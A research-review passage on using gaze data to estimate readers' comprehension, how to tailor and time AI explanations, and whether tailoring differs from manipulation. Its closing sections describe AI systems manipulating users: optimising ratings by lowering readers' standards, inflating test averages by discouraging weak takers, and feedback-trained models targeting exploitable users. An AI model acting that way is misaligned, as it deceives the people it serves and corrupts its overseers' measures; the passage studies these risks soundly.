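The two fixations look equally long by a common standard, but only the first is unusual against its reader's own baseline. Some people also slow down more than others for long and rare words, so a better baseline would be the time this reader usually spends on words of similar length and frequency.

The amount of data a baseline needs depends on the measure. With a standard deviation of 60 milliseconds in fixation duration, the 113 or so fixations in one newspaper paragraph give an average accurate to within about 11 milliseconds, with 95% confidence. Regressions are less frequent. If they make up 15% of a reader's saccades, one paragraph gives a range of roughly 8% to 22%, and ten paragraphs narrow it to 13% to 17%. These figures treat each eye movement as independent, so a baseline for a real reader would need somewhat more data.

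To judge whether a reader spent unusually long on a whole paragraph, the system needs the same reader's times on other paragraphs for comparison. With only one other paragraph, the typical error is 41% larger than if the reader's average time were known exactly. With five it is 10% larger, and with ten it is 5% larger. OneStop participants spent about 24 seconds on a paragraph, so reading ten would take about four minutes. The bank's explanation has only three paragraphs.

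For a new reader, the system can combine the reader's own average with the average of other readers. A common method gives the reader's own average a weight of *n* / (*n* + *k*) and the other readers' average the rest. Here *n* is the number of paragraphs the reader has read, and *k* is the variance within one reader's paragraphs divided by the variance between readers. If *k* is 2, three paragraphs give a weight of 0.6, so a reader who averages 300 milliseconds per word when others average 240 would have a baseline of 276.

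Baselines also become outdated. The participants in *Déjà Vu?* read faster as the session went on, and the best model became more likely to mistake a first reading for a repeated one. A baseline from the first few paragraphs would make ordinary reading an hour later look like skimming. But in an experiment of about 90 minutes, Makowski and colleagues could recognise students by their eye movements on a text left out of training. Eye-movement habits are therefore fairly reliable over one session, but this doesn't show that a baseline from last month would still work.

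Individual baselines could help a system infer comprehension, but this is unproven. On new texts, Shubi and colleagues found almost no improvement over using the text alone, even though their models had trained on other paragraphs read by the same people. A baseline also removes the reader effect, so it can hide people who struggle throughout. An employee who finds every paragraph confusing may read them all slowly, so none stands out. The system needs a test or a question about background to identify this person.

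### Who needs a different explanation

The best-supported reason to explain something differently to two people is that they differ in what they already know. In the expertise reversal effect, the method that works better for beginners works worse for people who know more. According to Chartered College's *Expertise Reversal Effect and its Instructional Implications*, "expertise" here means knowledge of the specific task. For an explanation of credit scoring, a new employee who once worked in that area would count as an expert, and a senior manager might not.

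A teachers' blog post, Learning and the Brain's *One Size Doesn’t Fit All*, gives two explanations for the effect. Beginners have to hold a lot of new information in working memory, so they benefit when someone else organises it. People who know the topic have room to explore, and heavy guidance may make them feel less in control.

The post summarises a 2025 meta-analysis by Tetzlaff, Simonsmeier, Peters and Brod, which combined 176 results from 60 studies with almost 6,000 participants. People with little prior knowledge learned more with high support, by about half a standard deviation (*d* = 0.505), but people with a lot of prior knowledge learned less with it (*d* = −0.428). The effect was strongest in higher education and smaller in languages and the humanities, and there were few studies of primary schools. The meta-analysis concerns teaching in general, so it is unclear whether the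 effect is as large for explanations of AI decisions.

These figures give a rough estimate of what tailoring could achieve. Suppose half the bank's employees know the topic well and half don't, and the software gives each employee the level of support that suits the group it assigns them to. If it classifies a proportion *q* of each group correctly, the average gain over giving everyone high support is ½ × [0.428*q* − 0.505(1 − *q*)] standard deviations.

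| Employees classified correctly | Average gain |
|---|---|
| 54% | 0.00 |
| 59% | 0.02 |
| 90% | 0.17 |
| 100% | 0.21 |

A classifier no more accurate than the single-question gaze models would achieve about a tenth of the possible benefit, and tailoring would do harm if accuracy fell below 54%. A short test of prior knowledge would probably be far more accurate, and the employee could take it before starting to read. If the two versions of the explanation count as two texts, expertise reversal is a reader-by-text effect, but software can predict it without monitoring anyone's reading.

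Knowledge and support both vary by degrees, with no exact line between beginners and experts. Learning and the Brain recommends opening a unit with questions that show roughly how much each student knows. In the bank example, the employee might be asked to predict how a missed payment affects two applicants with different histories. An employee who answers correctly could go straight to the decision, with the worked example available on request.

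Learning styles are a much weaker basis for tailoring. According to the theory, some people are visual learners and others auditory or kinaesthetic (learning through movement), and teaching should match. To support it, an experiment would have to show that visual learners score higher on a test after seeing diagrams and auditory learners score higher after listening. If both groups do better with diagrams, the diagrams are the better explanation. Learning and the Brain, citing a 2008 review by Pashler and colleagues, calls the theory thoroughly debunked. It also says that the best sense to use depends on the content, in which case the choice between a diagram and a paragraph would depend on the material rather than the reader.

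Kim and colleagues nevertheless use a preference for visual or textual material as an example of how users differ, even among experts who went to the same school and work on the same project. People may well have such preferences, but a system that follows them might get higher ratings without teaching anyone more.

Personal characteristics were also poor predictors in the most relevant study of AI explanations. In *User Characteristics in Explainable AI*, Nimmo, Constantinides and colleagues (2024) asked 149 people to check the decisions of a system that flagged toxic comments. For each comment, the interface highlighted the ten words that had most influenced the decision and showed their weights. After up to 20 minutes, participants rated their trust and understanding, then took a test, scored out of 15, on how the system worked.

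The researchers tested whether age, gender, experience with AI and five personality traits predicted people's test scores or how much they engaged with the explanations. Only age and openness to new ideas predicted the scores, with older people and more open people tending to score lower. Someone 30 years older scored about 1.7 points lower on average. Age and the five personality traits together explained about 11% of the variation in scores. None of the characteristics reliably predicted engagement.

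Participants' ratings of their own understanding were almost uncorrelated with their scores (*r* = 0.014). These ratings correlated weakly with trust (*r* = 0.204), while actual understanding did not (*r* = 0.029). If the system had adapted its explanations to make people feel that they understood, it might have raised their trust without improving their knowledge.

Nimmo and colleagues suggest that lay users may be more alike than different. Their result is good evidence against using these traits to choose explanations, but it doesn't show that everyone needs the same one. All participants received the same type of explanation, so the study could measure differences between readers but not whether some of them would have learned more from another type. Beginners and experts, for example, might score equally well with one explanation and still benefit from different ones.

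The participants also varied little in their experience with AI, the characteristic most likely to matter. On a scale from 0 to 10, 95% rated their experience between 1 and 4. The personality questionnaire had only ten items and is known to be less robust for openness, one of the two significant predictors. Unmeasured differences in knowledge or effort may account for some of the other 89% of the variation.

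### Reporting results reader by reader

An average score can hide the readers who do worse with a tailored explanation. Suppose ten employees all score 6 out of 10 after reading the standard explanation. With tailoring, eight score 7 and two score 4. The average rises from 6.0 to 6.4, but the software may have misclassified two beginners as experts and left out steps they needed. An evaluation should therefore report the spread of scores, the results of the lowest-scoring readers, and the share who scored lower than they would be expected to with the standard version. It should also report results separately for people with low and high prior knowledge.

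Some of the lowest scores are due to bad luck. If 100 equally able people each have an 80% chance of answering any question correctly, about 12 of them will score 6 or less on a ten-question test. Researchers can reduce this problem by using half the questions to find the readers who did worst and the other half to measure how badly they did. If those readers' scores on the second half are close to everyone else's, the explanation did not work worse for a particular group.

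Tailoring also makes explanations harder to compare. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that conversational explanations don't automatically produce something people can share, criticise and use to reach agreement, such as a list of the words that influenced a decision. They propose that the model write a summary at the end of the conversation, which people can then check and improve.

A summary helps an employee check what they were told, but it covers only that employee's conversation. One employee's summary might emphasise the missed payments and another's the short credit history. Both could be accurate, yet the employees might give the same applicant different reasons for the refusal. The bank should therefore also keep one standard explanation of each decision, fixed before any conversation begins, and let every employee read it beside the tailored one. Employees could then see what the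 software had left out of their tailored explanations, and an applicant who disputed the refusal would have a single account to challenge.

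## Deciding when and how to respond to an estimate

Whether the software should step in depends on the stakes as well as on the estimate of what the bank employee has understood. Even a good estimate isn't enough to decide, because unneeded help takes time and breaks concentration.

Let *p* be the probability that the employee needs help. Let *B* be the benefit of help to someone who needs it, after subtracting the time it takes, and *C* the cost of giving it to someone who doesn't. Helping has an expected value of *pB* − (1 − *p*)*C*, and doing nothing has a value of 0. The software should therefore intervene when

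*p* > *C* / (*B* + *C*)

The bank's earlier rule, which adds a worked example whenever the estimate of understanding falls below 0.5, is right only if *B* equals *C*.

About one in four warnings from the single-question gaze models would be correct, so after a warning *p* is about 0.25, and a response is worthwhile only if its benefit *B* is more than three times its cost *C*. Stopping the employee to work through an example will often fail this test. An optional gloss, such as an underlined phrase that opens a short definition, can pass because people who don't need it can ignore it, although its benefit is smaller because some confused people will ignore it too. The values of *B* and *C* in this table are invented.

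| Response | *B* | *C* | Threshold for *p* | Value at *p* = 0.25 | Value at *p* = 0.60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optional gloss | 4 | 0.5 | 0.11 | +0.63 | +2.20 |
| Interruption with a worked example | 10 | 5 | 0.33 | −1.25 | +4.00 |

With these values, the software should do nothing when *p* is below 0.11, show the gloss between 0.11 and 0.43, and interrupt above that.

The rule works only if *p* is a true probability, and many detectors produce scores that aren't. In *Zone out no more*, D'Mello, Mills and colleagues used gaze to detect mind-wandering. Readers in their training data reported it on 32% of pages, but the researchers balanced the data so that half the pages were wandering ones. If the detector's scores were accurate for the balanced data, a score of 0.5 would mean a probability of only about 0.32 in ordinary reading. At the chosen cut-off, the detector caught 71.5% of wandering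 pages and wrongly flagged 34.6% of the others, so about half of its flags would be correct.

Also, a confused or inattentive reader doesn't always need help. The employee might be confused by "short history" but work it out from the next sentence, or daydream through a paragraph about something they already know. A designer who uses the probability of confusion or inattention as *p* will therefore intervene too often.

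### What to offer, when, and at whose request

The kind of help a system gives affects how people read the rest of the text. After a flagged page, the system built by D'Mello and colleagues asked a multiple-choice factual question and suggested rereading if the answer was wrong. Some participants said they began skimming for keywords that might come up in a question. Mills, Gregg and colleagues (2020), in *Eye-Mind reader*, replaced these questions with requests to explain a concept covered over several pages, and saw less skimming in pilot tests.

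Interrupting a reader is risky even when the estimate is right. *From Gaze to Guidance* (Danry, Hernandez and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI assistant that receives video from smart glasses showing where the wearer is looking. In early pilots, the assistant interrupted people as they read, which frustrated them even when it had correctly identified a difficulty, so the researchers moved the help to the end of the passage.

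Interrupting students can help them learn. D'Mello and colleagues describe GazeTutor, a biology tutoring program that stopped mid-sentence and asked students to pay attention when they had looked away for five seconds. In a study of 48 students, it improved learning on questions that required deep reasoning, but only for high-aptitude students.

Waiting usually makes the estimate more reliable and the help less disruptive, but a reader may carry a misunderstanding into the next part. Mills and colleagues averaged the detector's scores over sections of three to five screens and intervened only between sections. In the bank's explanation, where the decision depends on the rule about short histories, the end of each paragraph would be a reasonable time to intervene.

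Each further interruption probably does more harm than the one before. D'Mello and colleagues therefore limited their system to 19 interventions in 57 pages and halved the chance of intervening on consecutive pages. They had first tried a fixed threshold, but some readers received many questions and others almost none. They replaced it with a random draw in which a score of 0.7 gave a 70% chance of a question. Randomising loses some expected benefit, because under the decision rule one action is better unless *p* is exactly at the threshold. But it would let researchers compare readers with the same score who did and did not receive help.

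When the estimate is uncertain, the software can make a tentative offer. Danry and colleagues instructed their assistant to hedge and to check with users before explaining anything. The software might mention, for example, that the employee spent some time on the sentence about short histories and ask whether to go through it. A wrong guess then takes up a few seconds of the employee's time. But the employee's "no" is only a self-report, so a short question about the rule would be a better check of understanding.

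Mills and colleagues were similarly cautious about marking. Their program scored explanations by comparing their words with those in model answers, and its scores correlated with human ratings at .667. It told readers that an answer was wrong only if the score was very low. It thanked them for answers with middling scores, and if it was sending them back to reread, it asked for a different answer. Pilot participants had complained about negative feedback on answers they considered partly right.

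The simplest way to avoid unwanted help is to wait for the reader to ask. *Keep Eyes on the Sentence* (2024) describes a system that lets English learners choose when to simplify a sentence, which its designers added after trying earlier versions. A request is strong evidence that someone wants help, but waiting for one misses readers who are confidently wrong. The software could use its estimate to choose where to place a gloss and let the reader decide whether to open it.

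### Testing whether the timing matters

Comparing an adaptive system with ordinary reading can't show that its estimates are useful. Questions and rereading help many people regardless of timing, so a system that intervened at random might also do better than ordinary reading.

In a yoked control, researchers pair each person who uses the adaptive system with someone who receives the same interventions at the same points, regardless of the second person's state. If the first person's gaze triggers questions on pages 5, 7, 10 and 25, the second person gets questions on those pages too. Both receive the same amount of help, so a reliable advantage for the adaptive group must come from matching the help to the reader.

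This comparison is demanding because a dull section makes many people's minds wander, so the controls' questions will often come at useful points too. The adaptive system therefore gets credit only for what it detects about the individual.

Mills and colleagues used this design with 35 pairs of students, who read a 6,500-word extract from an 1895 book on soap bubbles. The system never intervened after sections with an average mind-wandering score below .30 and always intervened after those above .66, up to a limit of ten interventions. Between those values it intervened at random, with a probability equal to the score. When it intervened, it asked the student for an explanation, such as when water will run through a sieve. After a poor answer, the student reread the section and tried again. Students received about five interventions on average.

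The groups did about equally well on tests immediately after reading. A week later, the adaptive group did better on new questions about both facts and inferences, but the difference was statistically significant in only one version of the analysis.

| Test after a week | Adaptive group | Yoked controls | Effect size (*d*) | *p*-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts, all questions | 55.9% | 52.9% | .194 | .152 |
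| Inferences, all questions | 43.6% | 39.4% | .263 | .162 |
| Facts, after the first intervention | 58.2% | 52.2% | .352 | .031 |
| Inferences, after the first intervention | 44.9% | 38.9% | .307 | .040 |

The last two rows leave out the 19% of questions that concerned sections before each pair's first intervention. Leaving them out made sense because the two groups' experiences were identical up to that point. Mills and colleagues dropped the same questions for both members of a pair, so neither group gained an unfair advantage. But they describe this analysis as a repeat of one that had found no effect, and it included four tests, so *p*-values of .031 and .040 are weak evidence. The gain was about one and a half more correct answers out of 24 on facts, and less than one out of 12 on inferences.

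The researchers had predicted that a delayed test would be more sensitive, because memories need time to consolidate, so the pattern is more credible than if it had been unexpected. Still, the study used one text, and at one of its two universities only 36 of the 54 participants returned for the second test.

It is also unclear whether gaze produced the advantage. Rereading was yoked too, so controls had to reread when their partner did, even if they had given a good explanation. In the adaptive group, rereading depended on each reader's own answers. Answers are much stronger evidence of understanding than gaze, so the adaptive group may have done better because the system responded to what they wrote.

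Two other results support this interpretation. The two groups' first explanations scored about the same (0.498 and 0.485 out of 1), but the adaptive group's should have been worse than the controls' if gaze had identified moments when they missed something. Mind-wandering scores also didn't predict the quality of the first explanation.

The adaptive group's explanations improved more after rereading than the control group's, by 0.143 compared with 0.066. But the adaptive group mostly reread after poor explanations, which had more room to improve, while some controls reread after good ones. The design would therefore tend to produce this difference even if the gaze estimates were useless.

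The earlier 2017 experiment by D'Mello and colleagues isolates the effect of gaze better. Its 52 controls received questions on the same pages as their partners in the adaptive group, but whether they reread depended on their own answers. The adaptive group answered 57.6% of the final questions correctly and the controls 58.1%.

D’Mello and colleagues emphasise the pages where the adaptive reader seemed attentive and the control's mind seemed to wander. On these, the adaptive group scored 64.3% and the controls 48.9% (*d* = .47), but attentive readers would probably do better than inattentive ones without any help. The opposite case is more informative, because adaptive readers whose minds seemed to wander scored 53.5%, close to the 56.6% of attentive controls. The questions may therefore have made up for most of what those readers missed. The difference wasn't significant, but with only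 43 pairs, that doesn't show that the two groups were equal. The experiment tested only facts, straight after reading, so it can't rule out the delayed benefit that Mills and colleagues reported.

These experiments give more support to fitting help to the reader than to using gaze to do it. They also don't show that targeted help is better than helping everyone. Mills and colleagues chose not to prompt their controls after every section because they expected the benefit of so many self-explanations to outweigh that of a few well-timed ones. When help is valuable and demands little of the reader, the threshold falls below almost every reader's *p* and the software doesn't need an estimator. The bank's explanation has three paragraphs, so the simplest policy might be to ask every employee one good question about each paragraph.

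### A gaze-aware assistant compared with a text-only one

Danry and colleagues built an assistant in which GPT-4.1 receives an image every half second, with a dot marking the wearer's gaze, and names the word or object the wearer is looking at. After the wearer finishes the passage, GPT-4.1 analyses the resulting list for signs of difficulty, such as a return to the same term. A voice assistant then uses this analysis in conversation.

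Thirty-six people each read one passage with this assistant and another with a version that inferred likely difficulties from the text alone. The comparison is strong, like the text-only baselines for estimators, because the second assistant also offered targeted help.

| Test | Gaze-aware | Text-only | Difference in percentage points (95% CI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall of facts | 96.3% | 88.9% | +7.4 (1.3 to 13.5) |
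| Definitions | 83.3% | 77.8% | +5.6 (−10.5 to 21.6) |
| Concepts | 51.9% | 49.1% | +2.8 (−10.3 to 15.8) |

Only the gain in recall was significant (*p* = .019). There were three recall questions per passage, so the gain amounts to eight more correct answers out of 108. Correcting for the three learning tests would lower the significance threshold to about .017, which this result narrowly misses. The intervals for definitions and concepts are wide enough to include either a useful benefit or some harm. Participants' ratings of their own understanding changed by about the same amount with both assistants.

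People still rated the gaze-aware analysis as more accurate, giving it 5.5 out of 7 compared with 4.3 for the other analysis. In a direct comparison on a further passage, 23 of the 36 preferred it. The accuracy difference disappeared on the more difficult passages, where Danry and colleagues suggest that both analyses flagged the same problems. Gaze data may therefore add least when the text is hard enough for a language model to predict what will confuse people.

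Interviews revealed mistakes that don't show in these averages. Several participants said the system mistook rereading or skimming for difficulty when they were checking a point or already knew the topic. One said the parts they reread were the ones they understood best. Another was comparing two terms to find the connection, but the assistant inferred that they wanted each term defined. Danry and colleagues suspect that their instruction to look for likely needs encouraged the model to read too much into ordinary behaviour. They could reduce this by letting the model report that it found no difficulty.

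### Aiming at comprehension or at engagement

Two smaller systems show how much it matters what a system estimates. One estimates which sentences a learner hasn't understood and simplifies them, while the other estimates a reader's engagement and adds a summary when the estimate is low.

Higasa, Tanaka and colleagues (2023) describe an early version of the simplifier in *Gaze-Driven Sentence Simplification for Language Learners*. They trained a separate model for each of 19 Japanese students, using gaze, sentence length and word difficulty to predict which sentences the student would mark as not understood. The models were right 74% of the time on average, but always predicting "understood" would have been right about 72% of the time, because students marked about 28% of sentences. The marks are self-reports, so the models can't learn to detect misunderstandings that the students didn't notice.

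In the 2024 version, 17 learners read faster and understood more with the simplifier than with online dictionaries and search engines, especially on complex sentences. This is encouraging evidence that quick simplification helps more than looking things up. But the comparison group had a different kind of help, so the improvement might have come from the simplified sentences, or from letting learners request them, rather than from the gaze estimates. A yoked control would show whether the estimates contributed anything.

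The early version replaced the original sentence on the page, which is risky because the reader has no sign that anything is missing. In one example from Higasa and colleagues, GPT-3.5 simplified a statement that an El Niño "is forming in its stead" to say only that one is happening, so the reader doesn't learn that it is replacing something else. In the bank example, a simplified sentence that dropped the words about short histories would be easier to read but would give the wrong rule. Showing both versions, an option the researchers planned to test, would let the reader check the simplification against the original.

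The second system estimates engagement every five seconds. *Gaze-Driven Adaptive Learning System With ChatGPT-Generated Summaries* (Santhosh, Dengel and Ishimaru, 2024) reports a test of it on 22 students. Half received a summary beside the paragraph whenever their predicted engagement was low, and the other half received no summaries.

Students with summaries gave higher ratings for engagement, comprehension and especially confidence. More of them also got perfect quiz scores, but Santhosh and colleagues report no significance test for the quiz results and gave no delayed test. Their *p*-values for the ratings match a test that treats around 220 document ratings as independent, which overstates the evidence because the ratings came from only 22 people. A summary also gives readers a second chance to learn the main points, so the study can't show that the timing helped.

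Low engagement is an odd trigger for a summary if the aim is to help readers understand. A bored loan officer who already knows the rule would get a summary, but an absorbed new employee who has the rule backwards would not.

### What well-aimed help can cost

Accurate, well-timed help may deprive people of practice at noticing their own confusion. An employee who always gets an explanation at the right moment has little reason to check whether a paragraph made sense, and may not notice a problem when reading without the software. The worry is realistic because unrestricted AI help can harm learning, but the experiments on gaze-driven help didn't test for this loss.

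Danry and colleagues argue, from indirect evidence, that gaze-aware help may shift some of the work of diagnosing difficulties from the user to the system. Users spoke an average of 57 words to the gaze-aware assistant, compared with 83 to the text-only one. In an exploratory analysis by another language model, users took the lead in 44% of conversations with the gaze-aware assistant and 67% with the text-only one. They may have done less of their own checking, or had fewer irrelevant explanations to correct.

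Other evidence suggests that some kinds of help encourage self-checking. Participants in D'Mello and colleagues' study said they paid closer attention once they realised they would be asked questions. Mills and colleagues chose self-explanation partly because earlier research had found that it helps readers monitor their comprehension and exposes gaps. Readers may also have little self-checking skill to lose, though help that replaces exercises such as listing keywords could still leave them less skilled than they might have become.

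To test whether an assistant weakens people's ability to judge their own understanding, researchers could have people use it for several weeks, then take it away and ask them to judge how well they understand new texts. The assistant would have weakened this ability if their judgements matched their test scores less closely than those of people who had practised without it.

Designers can include this loss in the decision rule. If *L* is the value of the practice lost each time the software gives needed help, the threshold becomes *C* / (*B* − *L* + *C*). In the earlier example of an interruption, an *L* of 4 would raise the threshold from 0.33 to 0.45. If *L* were as large as *B*, the software should never help, however certain its estimate.

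The software could also preserve some of the practice by asking the employee, before showing its own estimate, which sentence would be hardest to explain to the applicant. If the employee chooses the one about short histories, the software can explain it straight away. If not, it can ask about the fifteen-year history, so the employee has a chance to find the gap before the software points it out.

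## Whether tailoring can be separated from manipulation

Software that detects which sentence has confused a reader can explain that sentence, or it can rely on the reader not noticing what the sentence implies. This report has so far used "manipulation" to mean influence that bypasses or exploits a person's reasoning. That definition is enough for clear cases, but tailoring produces many unclear ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026) notes a problem with "bypasses". If it means that reasoning plays no part at all, hardly anything short of hypnosis counts as manipulation, and an ordinary guilt trip doesn't. If it covers every non-rational influence, graphic pictures of the dangers of smoking and dressing up for an interview both count.

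### Four accounts and one anxious patient

Suppose 90% of patients survive an operation and 10% die. A surgeon recommends it to a patient so anxious that the word "die" drives out everything else, and simplifies the risk by saying only that nine in ten people survive. This is true, but some evidence suggests that patients are more likely to choose an operation when they hear the survival rate instead of the death rate. Consider three surgeons:

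- The calming surgeon thinks the patient's fear is out of proportion and gives the survival figure so that the patient can weigh the operation properly. She doesn't mention that she chose it for this reason.
- The hurried surgeon gives the survival figure because patients who hear it agree sooner. He has never considered whether it helps them decide.
- The guilt-tripping surgeon gives both figures, then says that refusing would be selfish towards the patient's children. He knows this is unfair.

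*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines online manipulation as using information technology to covertly influence someone's decisions by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. Applied to surgeons, the definition covers the two who give only the survival figure, because the patient doesn't realise that the wording is affecting the decision. It doesn't cover the guilt trip, because the patient would almost certainly notice it.

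In a 1996 paper quoted by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Robert Noggle defines manipulation as an attempt to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the norms for them. A belief falls short if it is false, and an emotion if it doesn't suit the situation. The calming surgeon is trying to make the patient's emotions suit the situation, and the hurried one isn't trying to mislead anybody. The guilt-tripping surgeon is manipulating the patient because he tries to cause guilt that he knows is undeserved.

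Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, argues that manipulation is careless influence. In his later wording, the manipulator disregards whether the method reveals reasons for the other person to do, think or feel as the manipulator wishes. On this definition, the hurried surgeon, who cares only that the figure works, and the guilt-tripping surgeon are both manipulating the patient. The calming surgeon is not, because she chose her words to help the patient see the reasons.

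| Is it manipulation? | Calming surgeon | Hurried surgeon | Guilt-tripping surgeon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Susser and colleagues | Yes | Yes | No |
| Noggle (1996) | No | No | Yes |
| Klenk | No | Yes | Yes |

The calming surgeon is the most relevant example here, because software that adapts its wording to a reader without telling them resembles her. If the problem is that the change is hidden, the software should disclose it. But disclosure won't help much if the problem is carelessness, unless the designers also check that the new wording helps people reason.

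Klenk uses guilt trips to argue that manipulation needn't be hidden. Hidden influence needn't be manipulation either, since a patient may not notice what a nurse does during an operation. But he grants that the view that manipulation must be hidden has an advantage. If people see an influence and willingly go along with it, it is hard to say what was wrong with it, and if they go along unwillingly, it looks like coercion. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) distinguish manipulation from coercion this way in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, so for them an open guilt trip that the person doesn't accept is coercion. That is strained, because they also cite a definition of coercion as leaving someone only one acceptable choice, and this person can still refuse. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) more reasonably treats covertness as a good proxy for manipulation that fails for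 guilt trips and similar emotional pressure.

Werner (2024), in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation*, classes Noggle's 1996 definition as centred on the influencer, meaning that the influencer's own norms count. Suppose the calming surgeon has overlooked a heart condition that makes this patient's fear reasonable. She still isn't manipulating on Noggle's definition, because she meant to correct the patient's fear. Other philosophers ask whether the resulting belief or feeling is objectively faulty, and by that standard she might be manipulating. The objective standard is easier to apply to software, because software has no obvious view of how frightened a patient ought to be.

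Carroll and colleagues wrote their account for AI systems that may manipulate without their designers meaning them to. It has four parts, which can be applied to a chatbot that tells patients about the operation:

- Incentive: does the behaviour raise the reward the system receives in training? It does if the hospital rewards the chatbot for each patient who consents.
- Intent: can we understand the system as planning how its behaviour will affect its objective? One sign would be that the chatbot switches to another persuasive phrase when the survival figure stops working.
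- Covertness: how far are patients unaware of the way the chatbot is trying to change their beliefs or behaviour?
- Harm: would the patient have been better off if the chatbot had acted differently?

Carroll and colleagues don't combine these into a definition. An incentive is neither sufficient nor necessary, since a system may never act on it and an untrained system could manipulate by accident. Intent is hard to measure, but a definition that left it out would count an isolated accident during training as manipulation. Deciding which changes of belief are harmful requires a value judgement. Their account therefore describes the chatbot on each factor separately, without classifying it as manipulative or not. For example, the chatbot might have a strong incentive and act covertly, yet leave most patients better off.

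*Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) lists several places to look for a machine's intent: the intentions of the designers, of the product and of the user, and the foreseeable effects of the system. These can conflict. For example, the chatbot's designers may want informed patients while the hospital wants signed forms. Klenk's definition probably suits software best, because an outsider can check whether the design or training penalises wording that gets agreement without giving reasons.

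### The case for separating them by aim

The same user model can be used to teach or to manipulate, depending on what the software is designed to do. Suppose the bank's software estimates the probability that the employee would notice if an explanation left something out, at 0.9 for income, 0.8 for the missed payments and 0.2 for the rule about short credit histories. Software designed to teach would spend its time on the short-history rule, while software designed to get the employee to pass on refusals without objecting would leave that rule out if it were hard to defend.

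Kim and colleagues compare an LLM to a teacher, whose aim is for the student to understand. The philosopher Claudia Mills, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, says a manipulator treats reasons as "causal levers", so a bad reason that works is as good as a sound one. A teacher can't be satisfied with a bad reason, because the student will get the next question wrong. Designers choose the aim and can write it into the training, so on this view they can choose whether to build a teacher or a manipulator.

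The difference can be stated formally. Let *e* be the explanation and *b*(*e*) the reader's beliefs after reading it. The teaching objective is to maximise *T*(*e*), the score a reader with those beliefs gets on an independent test whose correct answers the system can't change, such as predicting the credit model's decisions on new applications.

The alternative is to maximise a reaction such as a rating or an agreement:

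*R*(*e*) = *r*(*b*(*e*), *m*(*e*))

Here *m*(*e*) stands for everything else about the reader that the explanation can change, including mood, trust and standards for a good explanation. Both objectives reward the system for changing the reader, but *T* rewards only changes that move the reader's answers towards the correct ones. *R* rewards any change that improves the reaction, so the system gains as much from lowering the reader's standards as from meeting them.

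This matters more when a system plans over a long period. Suppose a plain explanation gets a rating of 0.7 every day for ten days, a total of 7. If the system instead starts by persuading the employee that credit rules are too technical to check, it gets 0.5 on the first day but 0.9 on each of the other nine, a total of 8.6. A system that maximises each day's rating chooses the plain explanation, while one that maximises the ten-day total makes the employee easier to please. These numbers are invented, but Carroll and colleagues make the general point that longer horizons give a system more opportunities to manipulate.

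A system can change a test score without changing what readers understand. Suppose six of ten employees would score 80% and four would score 40%, for an average of 64%. If the test is optional and the system discourages the weaker four from taking it, the average rises to 80% even though nobody has learned anything. The system's objective therefore has to cover everyone who received an explanation, including those who gave up.

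### The case that they don't separate in practice

The bank can use the 0.2 for short histories to work out what the employee most needs to hear, or what it can most safely hide. A better estimator makes both uses more effective. An owner who switches from informing the employee to hiding things can keep all the data the employee provided while trying to learn.

Engineers also have to train the system on a measurement of understanding, and an accurate user model helps the system find ways to raise that measurement without improving understanding. Carroll and colleagues suggest that LLMs may sound authoritative even when wrong because confident wording led human raters to approve of their answers. A system can also learn to treat users differently. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues found that models trained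 on simulated feedback learned to target the 2% of users who were easy to exploit.

This argument is strongest as a claim about detection. It doesn't show that all tailoring is manipulation, because a pharmacist's knowledge of doses would be just as useful to a poisoner, and we can still tell dispensing from poisoning. But a poisoned patient falls ill, whereas a reader whose blind spot has been exploited won't, by assumption, notice what the software left out. Someone else has to check, because the reader can't be expected to tell whether the software is using its user model to inform or manipulate them.

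### The case that it is a matter of degree

Some philosophers doubt that manipulation has a sharp boundary. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Shlomo Cohen (2025) treats manipulation as a cluster of features, none of which is necessary or sufficient alone. They include exploiting someone's psychological weaknesses, lacking transparency and having unwanted effects on the person. An influence can have more or fewer of these features, and most of them come in degrees.

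Three things seem to matter most for tailored explanations. The first is disclosure, such as a note that the software skipped the paragraph on income because the employee seemed to know it. The second is the reader's power to object, for instance by opening the skipped paragraph or switching off the user model. The third is who chose the explanation's aim. An employee who asks to be able to explain a refusal to an applicant is in a better position than one whose employer has decided, without saying so, that employees should stop querying refusals.

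This view gives designers something to improve even when nobody agrees on a definition of manipulation. Carroll and colleagues similarly expect that less covertness will reduce unwanted manipulation, whether or not covertness is part of the definition. But each safeguard can be ineffective. A note about the user model may be too vague to mean anything, and employees can't object to an omission they haven't noticed. It is also unclear what the software should disclose, since a person may not know how the system decides, how engineers trained it, or even that it is operating.

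If tailoring differs from manipulation only by degree, it is unclear where designers should stop. Cass Sunstein doubts that manipulation can be defined precisely, but argues that an approximate definition is enough for a legal right against the forms that most deserve regulation. Designers could likewise rule out a few practices and treat the rest as better or worse.

### Four hard cases

An explanation can manipulate someone even if every sentence in it is true. Carroll and colleagues note that you can keep someone off a plane by telling them about recent crashes that really happened. The bank's software could likewise give the employee a true reason why the model refused an applicant, such as two missed payments, but leave out that a longer history might have saved the application.

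Every explanation leaves something out, so omission alone can't make an explanation manipulative. Some defenders of nudges (subtle changes to how people meet a choice) go further and argue that because a surgeon has to mention one figure first, choosing the order deliberately isn't manipulative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy responds with the example of a man who deliberately bumps a rival for a job out of the door of a crowded underground train. Some bumping was inevitable, but that doesn't excuse what he did on purpose.

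Using aim to separate tailoring from manipulation gives the right answer here only if the employee is tested on what the explanation omitted. Asking the employee to predict decisions on applicants with long histories would expose the gap, while a quiz on the text would miss it. Disclosure alone would be a weaker safeguard.

**The developer writes the comprehension test.** Suppose the bank asks, "Why was this refusal fair?" and marks "because missed payments predict default" as correct. An employee who understands the rule but thinks it unfair to newcomers loses the mark. The software then learns to produce agreement, even though its stated aim is comprehension.

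Scoring employees' predictions against the credit model's decisions removes part of this problem, because the bank can't mark a wrong prediction as right. But the bank can still choose the test cases, and if it picks only applicants who fit its official explanation, an incomplete explanation will score well. Someone who gains nothing from a high score should choose the cases, and the system shouldn't be trained on them. People who distinguish tailoring from manipulation by its aim have to accept that the aim depends on who controls the test, which is much of the matter-of-degree view.

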